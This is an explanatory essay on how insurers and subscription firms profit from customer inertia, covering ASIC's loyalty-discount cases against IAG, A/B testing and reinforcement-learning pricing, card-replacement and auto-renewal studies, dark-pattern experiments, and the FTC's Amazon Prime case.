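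ASIC's *23-179MR IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* reports that the insurer IAL failed to give more than 600,000 customers of its NRMA brand the full discounts it had promised between March 2014 and September 2019. IAL admitted breaking the law, and its A$40 million penalty was the largest the Federal Court had imposed on an insurer under Australia's financial consumer protection laws.

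In May 2019, while helping IAG refund customers of another business that sold IAG policies, the accounting firm Deloitte noticed possible faults in how IAG applied discounts. IAG then set up a task force to compare its pricing with its promises across many brands. By June 2022, it expected to refund A$380 million on about 4 million policies. The work had involved up to 300 people at a time and would cost an estimated A$115 million to administer. The refunds covered several kinds of discount failure, so they don't measure the effect of demand models.

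### ASIC's case over IAG's demand models

Deloitte's discovery led IAG to examine two other problems with renewal pricing. ASIC's separate lawsuit concerns home insurance that two IAG subsidiaries sold under the SGIO, SGIC and RACV brands. ASIC says the subsidiaries renewed more than a million of these policies between January 2017 and December 2022.

ASIC alleges that the companies calculated an initial premium, deducted loyalty discounts, and then added government charges. If so, a larger increase in the initial premium could cancel out a discount. For example, two neighbours might both start from a premium of A$1,000. One gets a 5% increase and no discount, and pays A$1,050. The other gets a 17% increase and a 10% loyalty discount, and pays A$1,053. The second neighbour's renewal notice shows a real deduction, but they still pay A$3 more than the neighbour who got no discount.

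The initial premium depended partly on a demand model. ASIC's *Second Further Amended Concise Statement* (2025) says the companies used three such models in succession, and lists model variables that also helped determine who qualified for a discount. For SGIO and SGIC, these included years since the customer first took out the home policy, consecutive years with the brand, how many of the brand's policies the customer held, and the amount of the loyalty discount. For RACV, they included years of membership, years with the home policy, and whether the customer received a multi-policy discount.

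ASIC has amended its case several times. The table shows, for each model, which brands ASIC's two main complaints about tenure covered after the November 2025 amendments.

| Demand model in use | Premiums relied on tenure in a way that could offset the discount | Longer-standing customers tended to get larger percentage increases |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 to January 2020 | SGIO, SGIC, RACV | SGIO, SGIC, RACV |
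| January 2020 to September 2021 | RACV | SGIO, SGIC, RACV |
| September 2021 to January 2023 | Not alleged | RACV, except buildings-only policies |

The dates suggest that the companies removed the disputed variables when they replaced the models, in 2020 for SGIO and SGIC and in 2021 for RACV. ASIC alleges that longer-standing customers of those brands still tended to get larger increases under the next model. If ASIC is right on both points, other variables may have acted as proxies for tenure, as they could in the worked example. ASIC doesn't offer that explanation in its pleadings, and the companies may have another.

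ASIC has also become more careful about what it says happened to customers. It used to allege that at least some people entitled to discounts had received larger increases because the model predicted they would stay. By September 2025 it had dropped that wording and was relying on tendencies across groups. Its latest filing adds a fallback argument that the companies acted unfairly even if the court doesn't find that loyal customers received larger increases. For that argument, ASIC needs to prove that the models tended to rate longer-standing customers as more likely to renew, and to prove its other claims about the discounts and the lack of disclosure.

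A customer who is likely to renew doesn't always get a large price increase. Someone who is 95% likely to renew at the current price might leave if it rose by 10%, and an optimiser that predicted this would hold the price down. The increase also depends on how sharply the customer's chance of renewing falls as the price rises, and on any limits the firm applies. To prove that loyal customers did worse, ASIC needs evidence about the initial premiums as well as the predictions.

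### What IAG knew

ASIC alleges that the companies knew the demand model was meant to direct larger premium increases to customers who were likely to stay. It also alleges that they did not know whether, or by how much, the tenure and multi-policy variables affected individual customers' premiums, and that it was unreasonable of them not to check whether the models were cancelling out the discounts they had promised.

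A large insurer could plausibly have been unaware of this. A demand model combines many variables, and the optimiser and price limits can change the effect of each one, so nobody can work out a customer's loyalty penalty by reading the code. An analyst could estimate it by calculating every renewal price twice, once with the customer's real tenure and once as if the customer had just joined. This estimate would miss any effect tenure had through other variables. Comparing average price increases by tenure would capture that effect, but would also include differences in risk.

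Emails that Justice Rofe quoted in a ruling on evidence show that IAG's executive manager for pricing needed help to explain how renewal prices were calculated. In June 2019, he asked colleagues whether they were confident that the renewal optimisation models handled discounts correctly. The next day he wrote to two of them, "I don't fully understand your description", and asked them to correct his diagram of how renewal pricing worked if it was wrong. He was trying to establish whether customers had received their full discounts, so the emails don't show what anyone knew about tenure.

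A more informative document, a technical paper written in June 2020 by an actuary on secondment to IAG, remains secret. ASIC had demanded any reports on how the renewal optimiser and customers' willingness to pay affected premiums and loyalty discounts. The companies acknowledged that the paper was covered by this demand, but refused to let ASIC use it in court on the grounds that its main purpose was to obtain legal advice. Rofe read the paper and agreed with them in February 2026, so ASIC could not put it before the trial judge. The paper might show what the companies understood by the time they were using the second model.

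### The defence and the trial

When ASIC sued in August 2023, IAG said its subsidiaries had "delivered on loyalty promises made to customers" and did not accept that they had misled anyone about the size of the discounts (The Motley Fool, *IAG share price takes a hit amid corporate watchdog action*, 2023).

ASIC's claim that the advertisements were misleading depends largely on what they promised. ASIC argues that by advertising loyalty discounts, the companies also told customers that they would not use tenure or likelihood of renewal in a way that might offset the discount. An insurer could break that promise even if it deducted the full advertised percentage. ASIC's claim would be much weaker if the advertisements promised only a deduction from whatever the initial premium turned out to be.

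The wording is also in dispute in a class action that the law firm Slater and Gordon brought for policyholders (The Nightly's *Victorian, SA and WA homeowners join IAG class action*). For SGIO and SGIC customers, the *Consolidated Statement of Claim* (2025) in the Supreme Court of Victoria covers renewals between May 2018 and May 2024. One plaintiff held the same SGIO contents policy from October 2009 until October 2023. In their *Defence* (2025) in the same court, the companies admit that her renewal certificates listed "Loyalty years" and "Number of policies" under the heading "Your Loyalty Discount". They add that the certificates contained no express statement that the discount was calculated from those figures.

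ASIC's case went to trial in April 2026, with IAG still contesting the allegations (Insurance News' *Court hears regulator's case against IAG*). The hearing on whether the companies broke the law ended on 1 May, and Justice Anderson reserved judgment. No ruling had appeared in the news by late November. ASIC wants fines and an order for the companies to publicise any penalty. Its claims all depend on the discounts the companies advertised, so winning every claim would not by itself stop an insurer that makes no such promises from charging more to customers who are likely to stay.

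## How A/B tests and reinforcement learning find weaknesses nobody specified

A renewal-pricing model predicts how customers will respond to a price. A firm can instead try different prices, page layouts and button labels on its customers and keep whichever make the most money. Nobody at the firm needs to know why customers behave as they do.

### One A/B test

An A/B test shows randomly chosen users different versions of something and compares a measured result. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft tested six designs for a search box on its property website. The box sent visitors to a partner's site, and Microsoft earned a fee when they used it. The winning design raised revenue per user by almost 10%.

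Suppose a streaming service charging £10 a month tests its cancellation page, which 10,000 subscribers open each month. A designer proposes a variant with an extra screen listing the programmes the subscriber would lose. Software randomly assigns 5,000 people to the current page and 5,000 to the new one, so any difference between the groups must come from the page or from luck. The metric is the share of each group still paying 30 days later, which is 20% for the current page and 23% for the new one.

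Analysts then check whether luck could explain the gap. If the two pages worked equally well, a gap of more than about 1.6 percentage points would appear in only one test in 20. The 3-point gap is larger than that, so the firm gives everyone the new page and uses it as the baseline for the next test.

### How small wins add up

Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas A/B-tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. If the streaming service runs one test a month for 18 months with the same success rate, it will adopt about six changes.

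| Page after each winning test | Share who stay |
|---|---|
| Original page with one "Cancel" button | 20% |
| Adds a screen listing programmes the subscriber would lose | 23% |
| Adds a question about the reason for leaving | 26% |
| Adds an offer of a month at half price | 30% |
| Makes "Keep my plan" a bright button and "Cancel" a small grey link | 34% |
| Asks for the password again | 37% |
| Moves the final confirmation to a separate screen | 40% |

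Twice as many people now stay. Each change has a respectable justification: the question collects feedback, the password stops someone else from closing the account, and the last screen prevents accidents. Nobody proposed a cancellation process with five extra steps and a faint link, and a manager who saw that plan at the start might have rejected it. But each test compared a new idea only with the previous winner, so no test compared the final version with the original.

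The designers may have suggested clearer wording as often as extra steps, but clearer wording helps people cancel, which lowers the metric, so those suggestions would be among the 12 failures. Customers face the same obstacles whether a firm arrives at them through a series of tests or designs them on purpose, as American regulators alleged Amazon did with its Prime cancellation process.

### What the metric leaves out

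Suppose that the half-price offer and the separate confirmation screen each keep 150 more subscribers. The 150 who accept the offer have decided that the service is worth £5. The other 150 close the page before the last screen, believing that they have cancelled. The two changes score equally on retention, but the confirmation screen would score higher on the next month's revenue, because its 150 subscribers pay the full price, £1,500 in total, while those who accepted the offer pay £750.

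Something similar happened by accident at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, when a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues found that these users made over 10% more searches each and brought in over 30% more revenue, because they had to search again and the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Bing's executives were trying to increase its share of searches and its revenue per search, so the bug was a success by those measures.

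Microsoft's analysts could tell that the results were poor by looking at them. A confusing cancellation page is harder for a firm's staff to recognise because they already know where the link is.

### Bandit algorithms

An A/B test keeps sending people to the worse version until it ends. A bandit algorithm, which takes its name from the one-armed bandits in casinos, shifts traffic towards better-paying options as results arrive. A simple one keeps an estimate of what each page earns per visitor. It usually shows the page with the highest estimate, but on perhaps one visit in ten it picks a page at random, so that it goes on learning about the others. After each visit, it updates the estimate for the page it showed:

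new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1, the estimate for a page is £2, and the reward is £10 if the subscriber stays and nothing if they leave. A subscriber who stays raises the estimate to £2.80. If the next one leaves, it falls to £2.52. Over thousands of visits, the estimate fluctuates around the page's true average reward.

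A bandit algorithm favours the winning version automatically, so nobody reviews the results and decides whether to adopt it. It can also estimate separately how much each version earns from different kinds of visitor. It might then learn that a faint grey link earns the most from people with old phones, without anyone asking whether those people have poor eyesight.

### Learning a sequence of prices

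The simple bandit treats each visit as complete in itself. Reinforcement learning deals with situations in which one action affects what can happen next, as when a cheap first year brings in customers who will later renew. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it applies this rule:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

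Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available there. The number γ, usually just below 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

A program using this rule can learn price walking without being programmed to do it. Suppose an insurer's policies cost £200 a year to supply. New customers buy at £150 but not at £200, because rivals charge less than that. At renewal, 60% of them accept a price of £320, and everyone leaves after the second year. The program can charge new customers £150 or £200 and renewing customers £200 or £320. It has no information about how they will respond, and all its estimates start at zero. α is 0.1 and, for simplicity, γ is 1.

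The first sale at £150 loses £50. The program's estimate for renewals is still zero, so its estimate for £150 falls to −£5. The first customer to renew at £320 brings a £120 profit, which raises the estimate for £320 from zero to £12. As more customers renew or leave, this estimate rises until it hovers around £72. Each new sale at £150 now counts as a £50 loss followed by a £72 gain, so the estimate for £150 climbs towards £22. Charging new customers £200 still earns nothing, because nobody buys.

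The program therefore learns to sell the first year at a loss and charge £320 at renewal. It stores four numbers, none of which represents loyalty or attention. It has to try prices at random sometimes, or it would give up on £150 after the first loss. Untried options also matter when rival sellers use pricing algorithms. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) shows that these algorithms can keep prices high together because they never learn that undercutting is profitable.

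### Steering people in the laboratory

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a reinforcement learner could find weaknesses in real people's decisions. They judged that training it directly on people would take too many trials, so they first trained a neural network to imitate choices that people had made in a simple task, then let the learner practise against the imitation. The software built this model of people from records of their choices, without being given a list of human biases. The researchers then tested the trained learner on new participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

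In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the learner decided which squares would carry a reward, and it was itself rewarded when the participant picked a particular target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't simply reward the target more often. The 157 participants still picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The learner assigned the target's rewards to turns when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to choose that one.

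These tactics were specific to humans. A learner trained against a Q-learning program instead achieved only 58% when tested on the imitation of human players.

The second task comes closest to testing inattention. Participants had to press the space bar for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The learner controlled only the order of the shapes. The 139 participants made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The learner had moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press the bar by mistake.

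The third task was an investment game. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units of money and chose how much to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the learner decided how much to pay back. Two versions of the learner used the same learning method but had different objectives. The first was trained to maximise its own total earnings. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and paid back nothing in the last round, much as a firm might follow an introductory offer with high prices. The second was trained to keep the two players' total earnings close together. It repaid more, and the gap between the players shrank.

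The conditions were artificial. Participants earned 40 cents plus a cent for each smiley face or unit of money, so they had little reason to be on their guard, and they couldn't compare offers or ask a friend, as customers can. The imitation of human behaviour may also be unreliable in situations the original records don't cover. In the first task, the learner steered the imitation to the target 76% of the time, somewhat more often than it steered real people.

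### Reinforcement learning with real prices

Well-documented uses of reinforcement learning in business are rare, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). One of the best known is on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, where a reinforcement learning system began setting the prices of real products in July 2018. Each day, it chose a new price for a product based on the product's current price, sales, visitor numbers and competition (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). To avoid costly early mistakes, Alibaba's engineers first trained the system on records of prices that staff had set.

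For 500 luxury items, mostly handbags and clothes, the reward was profit per visitor. During a 15-day sale, the learner made money overall, while staff pricing 2,000 similar items made a loss because they cut prices below cost. The learner also priced below cost on the eleventh day, and Liu and colleagues say this raised its profits over the rest of the sale. For 1,000 everyday goods, the reward was the change in revenue per visitor. Revenue per visitor grew about five times as much, year on year, as it did for 3,000 similar products priced by staff. The staff were easy to outperform because they usually set a price at the start of the month and changed it only if revenue was disappointing.

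Rawat also describes a 2015 trial at five budget hotels in Shanghai. The learner set the average discount, and its reward was booking revenue net of cancellations. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% compared with a weighted combination of other hotels.

Neither system could single out inattentive customers. Liu and colleagues say it is illegal to show customers different prices at the same time, so everyone who viewed a Tmall product on a given day saw the same price. The hotel system worked with a few broad booking channels. These trials show that learning systems can raise revenue in real markets, but the evidence that such a system would discover customer inertia from reward alone still comes from laboratory tasks and theoretical models.

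### Who is responsible for an unplanned discovery

People make the decisions that lead software to exploit customers, even when a firm can truthfully say that nobody designed the final page or price to do so.

People choose what these systems optimise. Facebook's system for deciding which notifications to send, which Rawat also describes, records measures such as users' activity and interactions, and engineers set the weights that combine these into a reward. They included a penalty for each notification sent, to limit the number. A subscription firm could likewise penalise its software for keeping customers who didn't mean to stay. Developers face the same choice when they train language models on users' approval or on sales.

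People choose the options that these systems test. An A/B test can select a faint grey link only if a designer has drawn one. Reinforcement learning can find combinations that nobody listed, but only within limits that engineers set. On Tmall, for example, engineers kept each product's price between its highest and lowest levels over an earlier period.

Regulators can use a firm's A/B tests as evidence of what it knew. In 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused the credit services company Credit Karma of falsely telling people they were "pre-approved" for credit card offers. For many of these offers, lenders turned down almost a third of applicants. Credit Karma's A/B tests had shown that people were more likely to click on "pre-approved" than on a claim that their odds were "excellent". The FTC treated this as evidence that the company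 knew the word gave a false sense of certainty.

Click rates are weak evidence of deception on their own, because honest wording can also attract clicks. But Credit Karma's training materials for customer service staff listed confusion about being declined for a pre-approved card as a common problem, so the company had information about the harm as well as the gain. The settlement required Credit Karma to pay $3 million and to keep records of its A/B tests and other research on users.

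The streaming service's best defence is that different people made each small decision and nobody saw the whole process. That is a strong defence against a charge of planning but a weak one against a charge of carelessness, because anyone at the firm could have tried to cancel an account. When a bandit algorithm or a reinforcement learner makes the changes, nobody approves each one, so more of the responsibility falls on the people who chose the reward and the limits and switched the system on.

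### What would stop the process

Firms can measure results over a longer period to avoid choosing a contract that raises revenue only at first. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) studies a European newspaper that offered more than a million readers subscriptions that either renewed or ended automatically. Automatic renewal would have looked better in a short test of revenue, because many readers who signed up then took no action. But most readers foresaw their own inertia. Offering automatic renewal reduced the number who took out a subscription by 35%, and total subscribers by 23% over 20 months.

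Kohavi and colleagues recommend customer lifetime value as a general guide. At Bing, they made the number of sessions per user a key measure, because satisfied users come back more often.

Optimising for long-run metrics such as customer lifetime value protects customers who eventually notice a problem and leave, or who see it coming and never join. It doesn't protect people who never notice, because their inattention makes their lifetime value high. British insurers used lifetime-value models and still raised prices for loyal customers.

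A firm therefore also needs to measure whether customers wanted the result. A week after subscribers open the cancellation page, it could ask a sample of them whether they had meant to stay. It could count complaints and refund requests, although these miss people who still haven't noticed the charge. It could also check whether subscribers keep using the service.

The streaming service could measure the combined effect of many small changes by keeping a hold-out group, a random 5% of subscribers, on the original cancellation page throughout the 18 months. Suppose that, of every 1,000 people who open the original page, 200 stay subscribed and 150 of those watch something in the next three months. With the new page, 400 stay and 180 of those watch something. The changes kept 200 more subscribers but added only 30 viewers, so most of the extra subscribers are probably paying for something they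 don't want.

The firm could then refuse any change that increases payments without a matching increase in use. In this example, it could lose up to 170 paying subscribers for every 1,000 people who try to cancel. Managers whose targets depend on retention are unlikely to adopt the rule unless refunds, lost reputation or regulators make those subscribers expensive to keep.

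## How subscriptions earn money from people who forget or fail to cancel

Firms can earn money from unwanted subscriptions at sign-up, renewal and cancellation. People may join without meaning to, or take a free trial that becomes a paid plan. The firm then charges their card every month unless they cancel. If they notice the charge and try to cancel, a slow or confusing process may make them give up.

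Many free trials ask for card details at the start, so that billing can begin later without another decision from the customer. Some firms also preselect the subscription on the page, so customers join unless they deselect it.

Black (2026), in *Time To Start Preparing For The New UK Subscription Contracts Regime*, cites government research suggesting that unclear terms and complex cancellation policies lead UK consumers to spend around £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want, or between £50 and £60 a household. Her note, written for a law firm's clients, gives no method for the figure. The method matters because a survey that asked people which subscriptions they didn't want would miss charges they had never noticed and include some they grumble about but choose to keep.

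### What happens when a card is replaced

Payment records can show how many people leave a service when they have to decide whether to keep it. In the *American Economic Review*, Einav and colleagues measured this for ten subscription services, using the months when a bank replaced a subscriber's expired, lost or stolen card. In those months, subscribers who do nothing usually lose the subscription instead of paying again.

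The economists had transaction data from a large card network for August 2017 to December 2021, covering roughly 30% of the services' subscribers. They started with 69 services and kept ten large ones that billed monthly and that they could identify reliably. They agreed with the network not to name the services, so they call them A to J. The ten include sellers of entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers.

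One study followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years, choosing people whose cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up. In ordinary months, the average service lost 2% of its original subscribers. Around a card replacement, it lost 8% a month for two months. The loss is spread over two months because the records don't show exactly which month the card changed. One service, Service I, lost 1% in an ordinary month and 15% around a replacement. The drop came with the card change whether that was after 6, 12 or 18 months, so it wasn't simply due to people tiring of a service after a year.

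Spending on groceries and petrol returned to its old level after the card was replaced, so people hadn't generally switched to other cards, though some subscribers might have moved the subscription payment to another card while they waited for the new one. Einav and colleagues also cite a Danish study in which subscribers whose payments failed were 70% more likely to cancel.

### Forgetting and not bothering

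The inattention model starts with v, the value of the service to a subscriber in a given month minus its price. This changes over time:

vₜ = ρvₜ₋₁ + εₜ

ρ is how much of last month's opinion of the service carries over, and ε is a random change. An attentive subscriber cancels as soon as v falls below zero. The chance that a subscriber is attentive is λ in an ordinary month and 100% when the card changes.

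The average estimate of λ was 0.18, meaning that subscribers made a decision about once every five or six months. Estimates ranged from 0.045 for service I (once every 22 months) to 0.5 for service G (once every two months).

Suppose 1,000 people take a free month of a £10 service, and 700 of them decide they don't want it. If each has an 18% chance of remembering to cancel before each payment, they will make an average of 4.6 payments each, and the firm will collect about £32,000 from them. It would collect about £7,000 if they were as attentive as service G's subscribers, and about £149,000 if they were as attentive as service I's.

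In the switching-cost model, where κ is the cost of acting, subscribers cancel in an ordinary month only if v is below −κ. When their payment card changes, they have to act to stay, so they renew only if v is above κ. Subscribers whose v is between −κ and κ stay in ordinary months but leave when the card changes, which produces the same sudden drop.

For three services, this model works only if switching costs are at least three times the average new subscriber's gain from the service. Einav and colleagues regard some of their estimates as implausibly large, which favours inattention as the explanation. So does a survey they cite, in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions and the average respondent spent more than three times their first guess.

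### How much revenue depends on it

The economists simulated ten years of payments with and without inertia to estimate how much extra revenue it brought the firms. The table shows their estimates.

| Model | Lowest service | Average of the ten | Highest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 14% | 87% | 230% |
| Switching costs | 17% | 120% | 259% |

The range is wide partly because inattention raises revenue most when people soon stop wanting a service. Service B's subscribers would leave after an average of 3.9 months if they were attentive every month, but at their estimated level of attention they stay for 14.2 months. Service D's subscribers are attentive half as often as Service B's, but their inattention raises revenue by only 59%, because more than a quarter of them would never cancel anyway.

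The 120% includes money from some people who didn't want to leave. To remove inertia in the switching-cost model, the economists made subscriptions cancel by default every month, so that renewing took effort instead. Some people who mildly liked the service would then leave because renewing was a nuisance, so the calculation counts their payments as revenue from inertia.

Other assumptions could raise or lower the estimates. Some firms may receive new card details automatically, so fewer subscribers would have to choose whether to continue when their card is replaced. If only half of subscribers became attentive when their card changed, inertia would roughly triple revenue under the inattention model. The simulations also treat every cancellation as permanent, but about 20% of accounts that lapsed for two months or more came back during the study, so firms would lose less from attentive customers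 than the simulations suggest.

The extra revenue was higher among the 1.4% of cardholders who had taken a cash advance. This is an expensive way to borrow, and the economists treat it as a sign of low financial sophistication. In the inattention model, inertia more than tripled the revenue from this group. The economists found no meaningful differences by the demographics of the area where people did most of their shopping.

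People quote two different headline figures from this research. In the abstract of their 2023 working paper, Einav and colleagues reported that inattention raised revenue by "between 14% and more than 200%", the range across the ten services. They used only the inattention model in that paper. In the published abstract, they wrote that frictions "roughly double" revenue with initial subscribers held fixed, which summarises the averages from both models. The headline changed because they reported an average instead of a range and added a second model. Their estimate of inattention hardly changed. The average was 87% both in their slides from November 2023 and in the final version.

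### Simulated remedies

The economists also simulated a rule under which a subscription ends unless the customer actively renews it at set intervals.

| Customer must renew | Extra revenue if the cause is inattention | Extra revenue if the cause is switching costs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 87% | 120% |
| Every 24 months | 80% | 110% |
| Every 12 months | 67% | 92% |
| Every 6 months | 49% | 63% |
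| Every 3 months | 28% | 30% |
| Every month | 0% | 0% |

A choice every six months removes nearly half of the extra revenue in either model, but an annual choice removes less than a quarter. For a service like B, an annual choice would come about eight months after the typical attentive subscriber would have left.

Frequent renewals also burden people who want to keep the service, and some would lose it by mistake. Einav and colleagues suggest that firms selling digital services could instead ask for renewal only when an account has been dormant for some time. *Discussion*, Strulov-Shlain's comments on the study at an FTC conference, proposes refunding part of the fee for any period when the customer doesn't use the service. Either rule would require the firm to act on signs of inattention already in its records.

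### People who stay away

In these simulations, the same people sign up under any rule. But some people avoid subscriptions because they expect to forget about them, and they might sign up if there were a safeguard. Strulov-Shlain argues that the study therefore overestimates how much firms gain from inattention and underestimates how much customers would gain from safeguards. He says a safeguard could, in theory, even raise revenue. Suppose 1,000 people join an automatically renewing service and pay for an average of ten months. If a safeguard cut the average to six months but attracted 1,700 people, the firm would sell 10,200 months instead of 10,000.

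He is also one of the economists who ran the newspaper experiment, in which 35% fewer people subscribed during the promotion when the offer renewed automatically. Miller and colleagues showed promotional offers to 1.4 million people who reached the European newspaper's paywall between May and August 2018. The offers lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. Some offers renewed automatically, first at a reduced rate and then at €34.99 a month, and others ended unless the reader chose to continue. To cancel, readers had to phone, email, write a letter or use the website's contact page.

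Automatic renewal kept people subscribed after they had stopped reading. Among readers who took a two-week trial for €0.99, 47% of those with automatic renewal were still subscribed in the following fortnight, compared with 16% of those without it. Half of the subscribers kept by automatic renewal didn't visit the website once in that fortnight, compared with 9% of those who had chosen to renew. Each group had fewer than 100 continuing subscribers, but the gap is large.

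The economists estimated that a subscriber who wanted to cancel had about an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. That is close to the 82% implied by the average λ in the American card data, although the studies used different methods in different countries.

In the main estimates, 46% of readers were inert, and only 8% of these inert readers were unaware of their inertia. Other ways of selecting the sample raised that share to as much as 17%. Unaware readers were up to five times as common among people who accepted automatic renewal as among readers in general, so a study of existing subscribers alone will overstate how naive customers are.

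Automatic-renewal offers also deterred some readers from subscribing to the newspaper later. Over the 20 months after the promotion, when everyone could buy the same contracts, readers who had seen such an offer were 7% less likely to subscribe. Those deterred included people whose earlier browsing suggested that they would have read a lot.

The newspaper earned about 2.5 cents more for each reader who saw an offer with automatic renewal, compared with average revenue of about 29 cents per reader, although by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant. That gain is far smaller than the doubling in the card study, but the two figures measure different things. Readers in the other group could still move on to the newspaper's standard subscription, which renewed automatically, so the experiment changed only how the trial ended.

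The economists estimated that the trials persuaded only about 0.1% of the people who took one that the newspaper was worth its full price. The share may be so low because readers already knew the paper from its free articles.

Readers could avoid automatic renewal because the newspaper told them about it before they signed up. People who don't realise they are joining anything don't have that chance.

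### Experiments with dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not make if informed and unhindered. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how well these designs work by trying to sell people a service they had not asked for.

The participants in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Strahilevitz, 2022) were American adults, in samples weighted to match the online population by age, sex, race, region and education. They answered what looked like a survey about privacy. At the end, the researchers told them they had been enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and varied what participants had to do to decline it. Deceptive Patterns, a website about manipulative design, shows the control version, which displayed the benefit and cost in bold above two plain options, "Accept" and "Decline".

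In *Dark Patterns* (University of Chicago Law School), Luguri and Strahilevitz report that people who saw a mildly manipulative design were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled as the control group, and people who saw an aggressive one were almost four times as likely. The participants believed that their own money was at stake, but the researchers took no payments and told them the truth afterwards.

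Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well at getting people to accept a plan, while the plan's price had little effect on how many accepted (Luguri and Strahilevitz). If price matters this little, a firm using these designs has little reason to lower it.

The mild version was also less likely to anger people, according to the University of Chicago Law School. A firm that cares about its reputation might therefore prefer a few small obstacles to a very aggressive page, and regulators who rely on complaints would hear less about those obstacles.

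The experiment measured a single decision at the end of a survey, when some people may have wanted to finish quickly. It doesn't show how long they would have kept paying. But they thought they already had the plan, so declining it was much like cancelling a subscription. The results are therefore relevant to both signing up and cancelling.

### The case against Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime, a membership that includes free delivery and video streaming, cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year when the FTC sued Amazon in June 2023. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) accuses the company of enrolling millions of people without their consent and obstructing those who tried to cancel. Amazon disputes the FTC's account, which follows.

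Before paying, shoppers had to get past a page advertising Prime. In one version, a large orange button said "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and pressing it started a free trial that would turn into a paid membership. To refuse, shoppers had to click a small blue link saying "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom. Anyone who pressed the button joined Prime, even if they then abandoned their purchase.

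Another version preselected free same-day delivery with a Prime trial, so shoppers joined unless they picked a different delivery option. The order total on the last page did not include Prime's price. That total was correct for the day because the first month was free, but it did not indicate that charges would follow.

People could join Amazon Prime with one or two clicks, but cancelling on a computer took at least six. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

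| Click | Where it led |
|---|---|
| Prime link in the account menu | The Prime account page |
| "Manage Membership" | A menu with "End Membership" as its last option |
| "End Membership" | A review of the Prime services the member had used, with links to use them again |
| "Continue to Cancel" | Other payment plans, discounts and a warning about lost offers |
| "Continue to Cancel" | Five options, including a reminder, a pause and an end date |
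| "End Now" | The end of the membership |

Most of the other links in Amazon's cancellation process took members out of it without cancelling their membership. Amazon introduced the process in 2016 and left it largely unchanged in the United States until about April 2023. It also limited online refunds to one monthly charge, so someone who discovered several months of unwanted payments had to contact customer service to ask for more.

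### What Amazon knew

The documents in the complaint are much stronger evidence of what the company knew than anything in the insurance cases. Amazon had surveyed people who cancelled and found that some had never meant to join. In September 2020, it estimated how many members didn't know they had subscribed. The public version of the complaint omits the numbers, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

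Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers, so a page that prevented accidental sign-ups would have counted against the department. According to the FTC, a senior executive told staff in June 2019 not to address accidental enrolment unless they could also maintain subscriber numbers. One internal memo rejected "clarifying" the enrolment process because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. In December 2020, executives took part in a decision to reverse changes that would have helped prevent accidental sign-ups.

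Some employees objected. One wrote to the vice-president in charge of Prime that "we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for", while colleagues congratulated each other on changing the colour of a headline.

If the FTC's account is right, Amazon's managers learned that some page designs were harming customers and kept them because the alternatives would have left Amazon with fewer subscribers. The evidence on cancellation is more mixed. The FTC says the main purpose of the process was to thwart people who wanted to leave, but it also says in its complaint that Amazon designed the process to tell members what benefits they would lose and what other ways they could pay. Amazon could have put that information on a single page with a working cancel button.

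### The settlement

Before the trial, the court rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague to enforce and its defences based on fairness (Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025)). The jury trial began on 22 September 2025. Amazon settled on the fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict.

Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion. The FTC says $1 billion is a civil penalty, the largest it has obtained for a rule violation. The other $1.5 billion is for refunds to an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or trouble cancelling, about $43 each, or roughly three monthly fees. According to the complaint, Prime's subscription revenue was $25 billion a year, so the whole payment equals about five weeks of revenue. Without the missing numbers, it is impossible to judge whether the payment is more than Amazon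 earned from unwilling members.

Amazon must also give shoppers a clear button to decline Prime, state the price and renewal terms prominently, and let people cancel easily, the same way they joined. The order lasts for ten years (Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*). Two executives must comply with it for three years but pay nothing, and the FTC's case against a third ended without an order.

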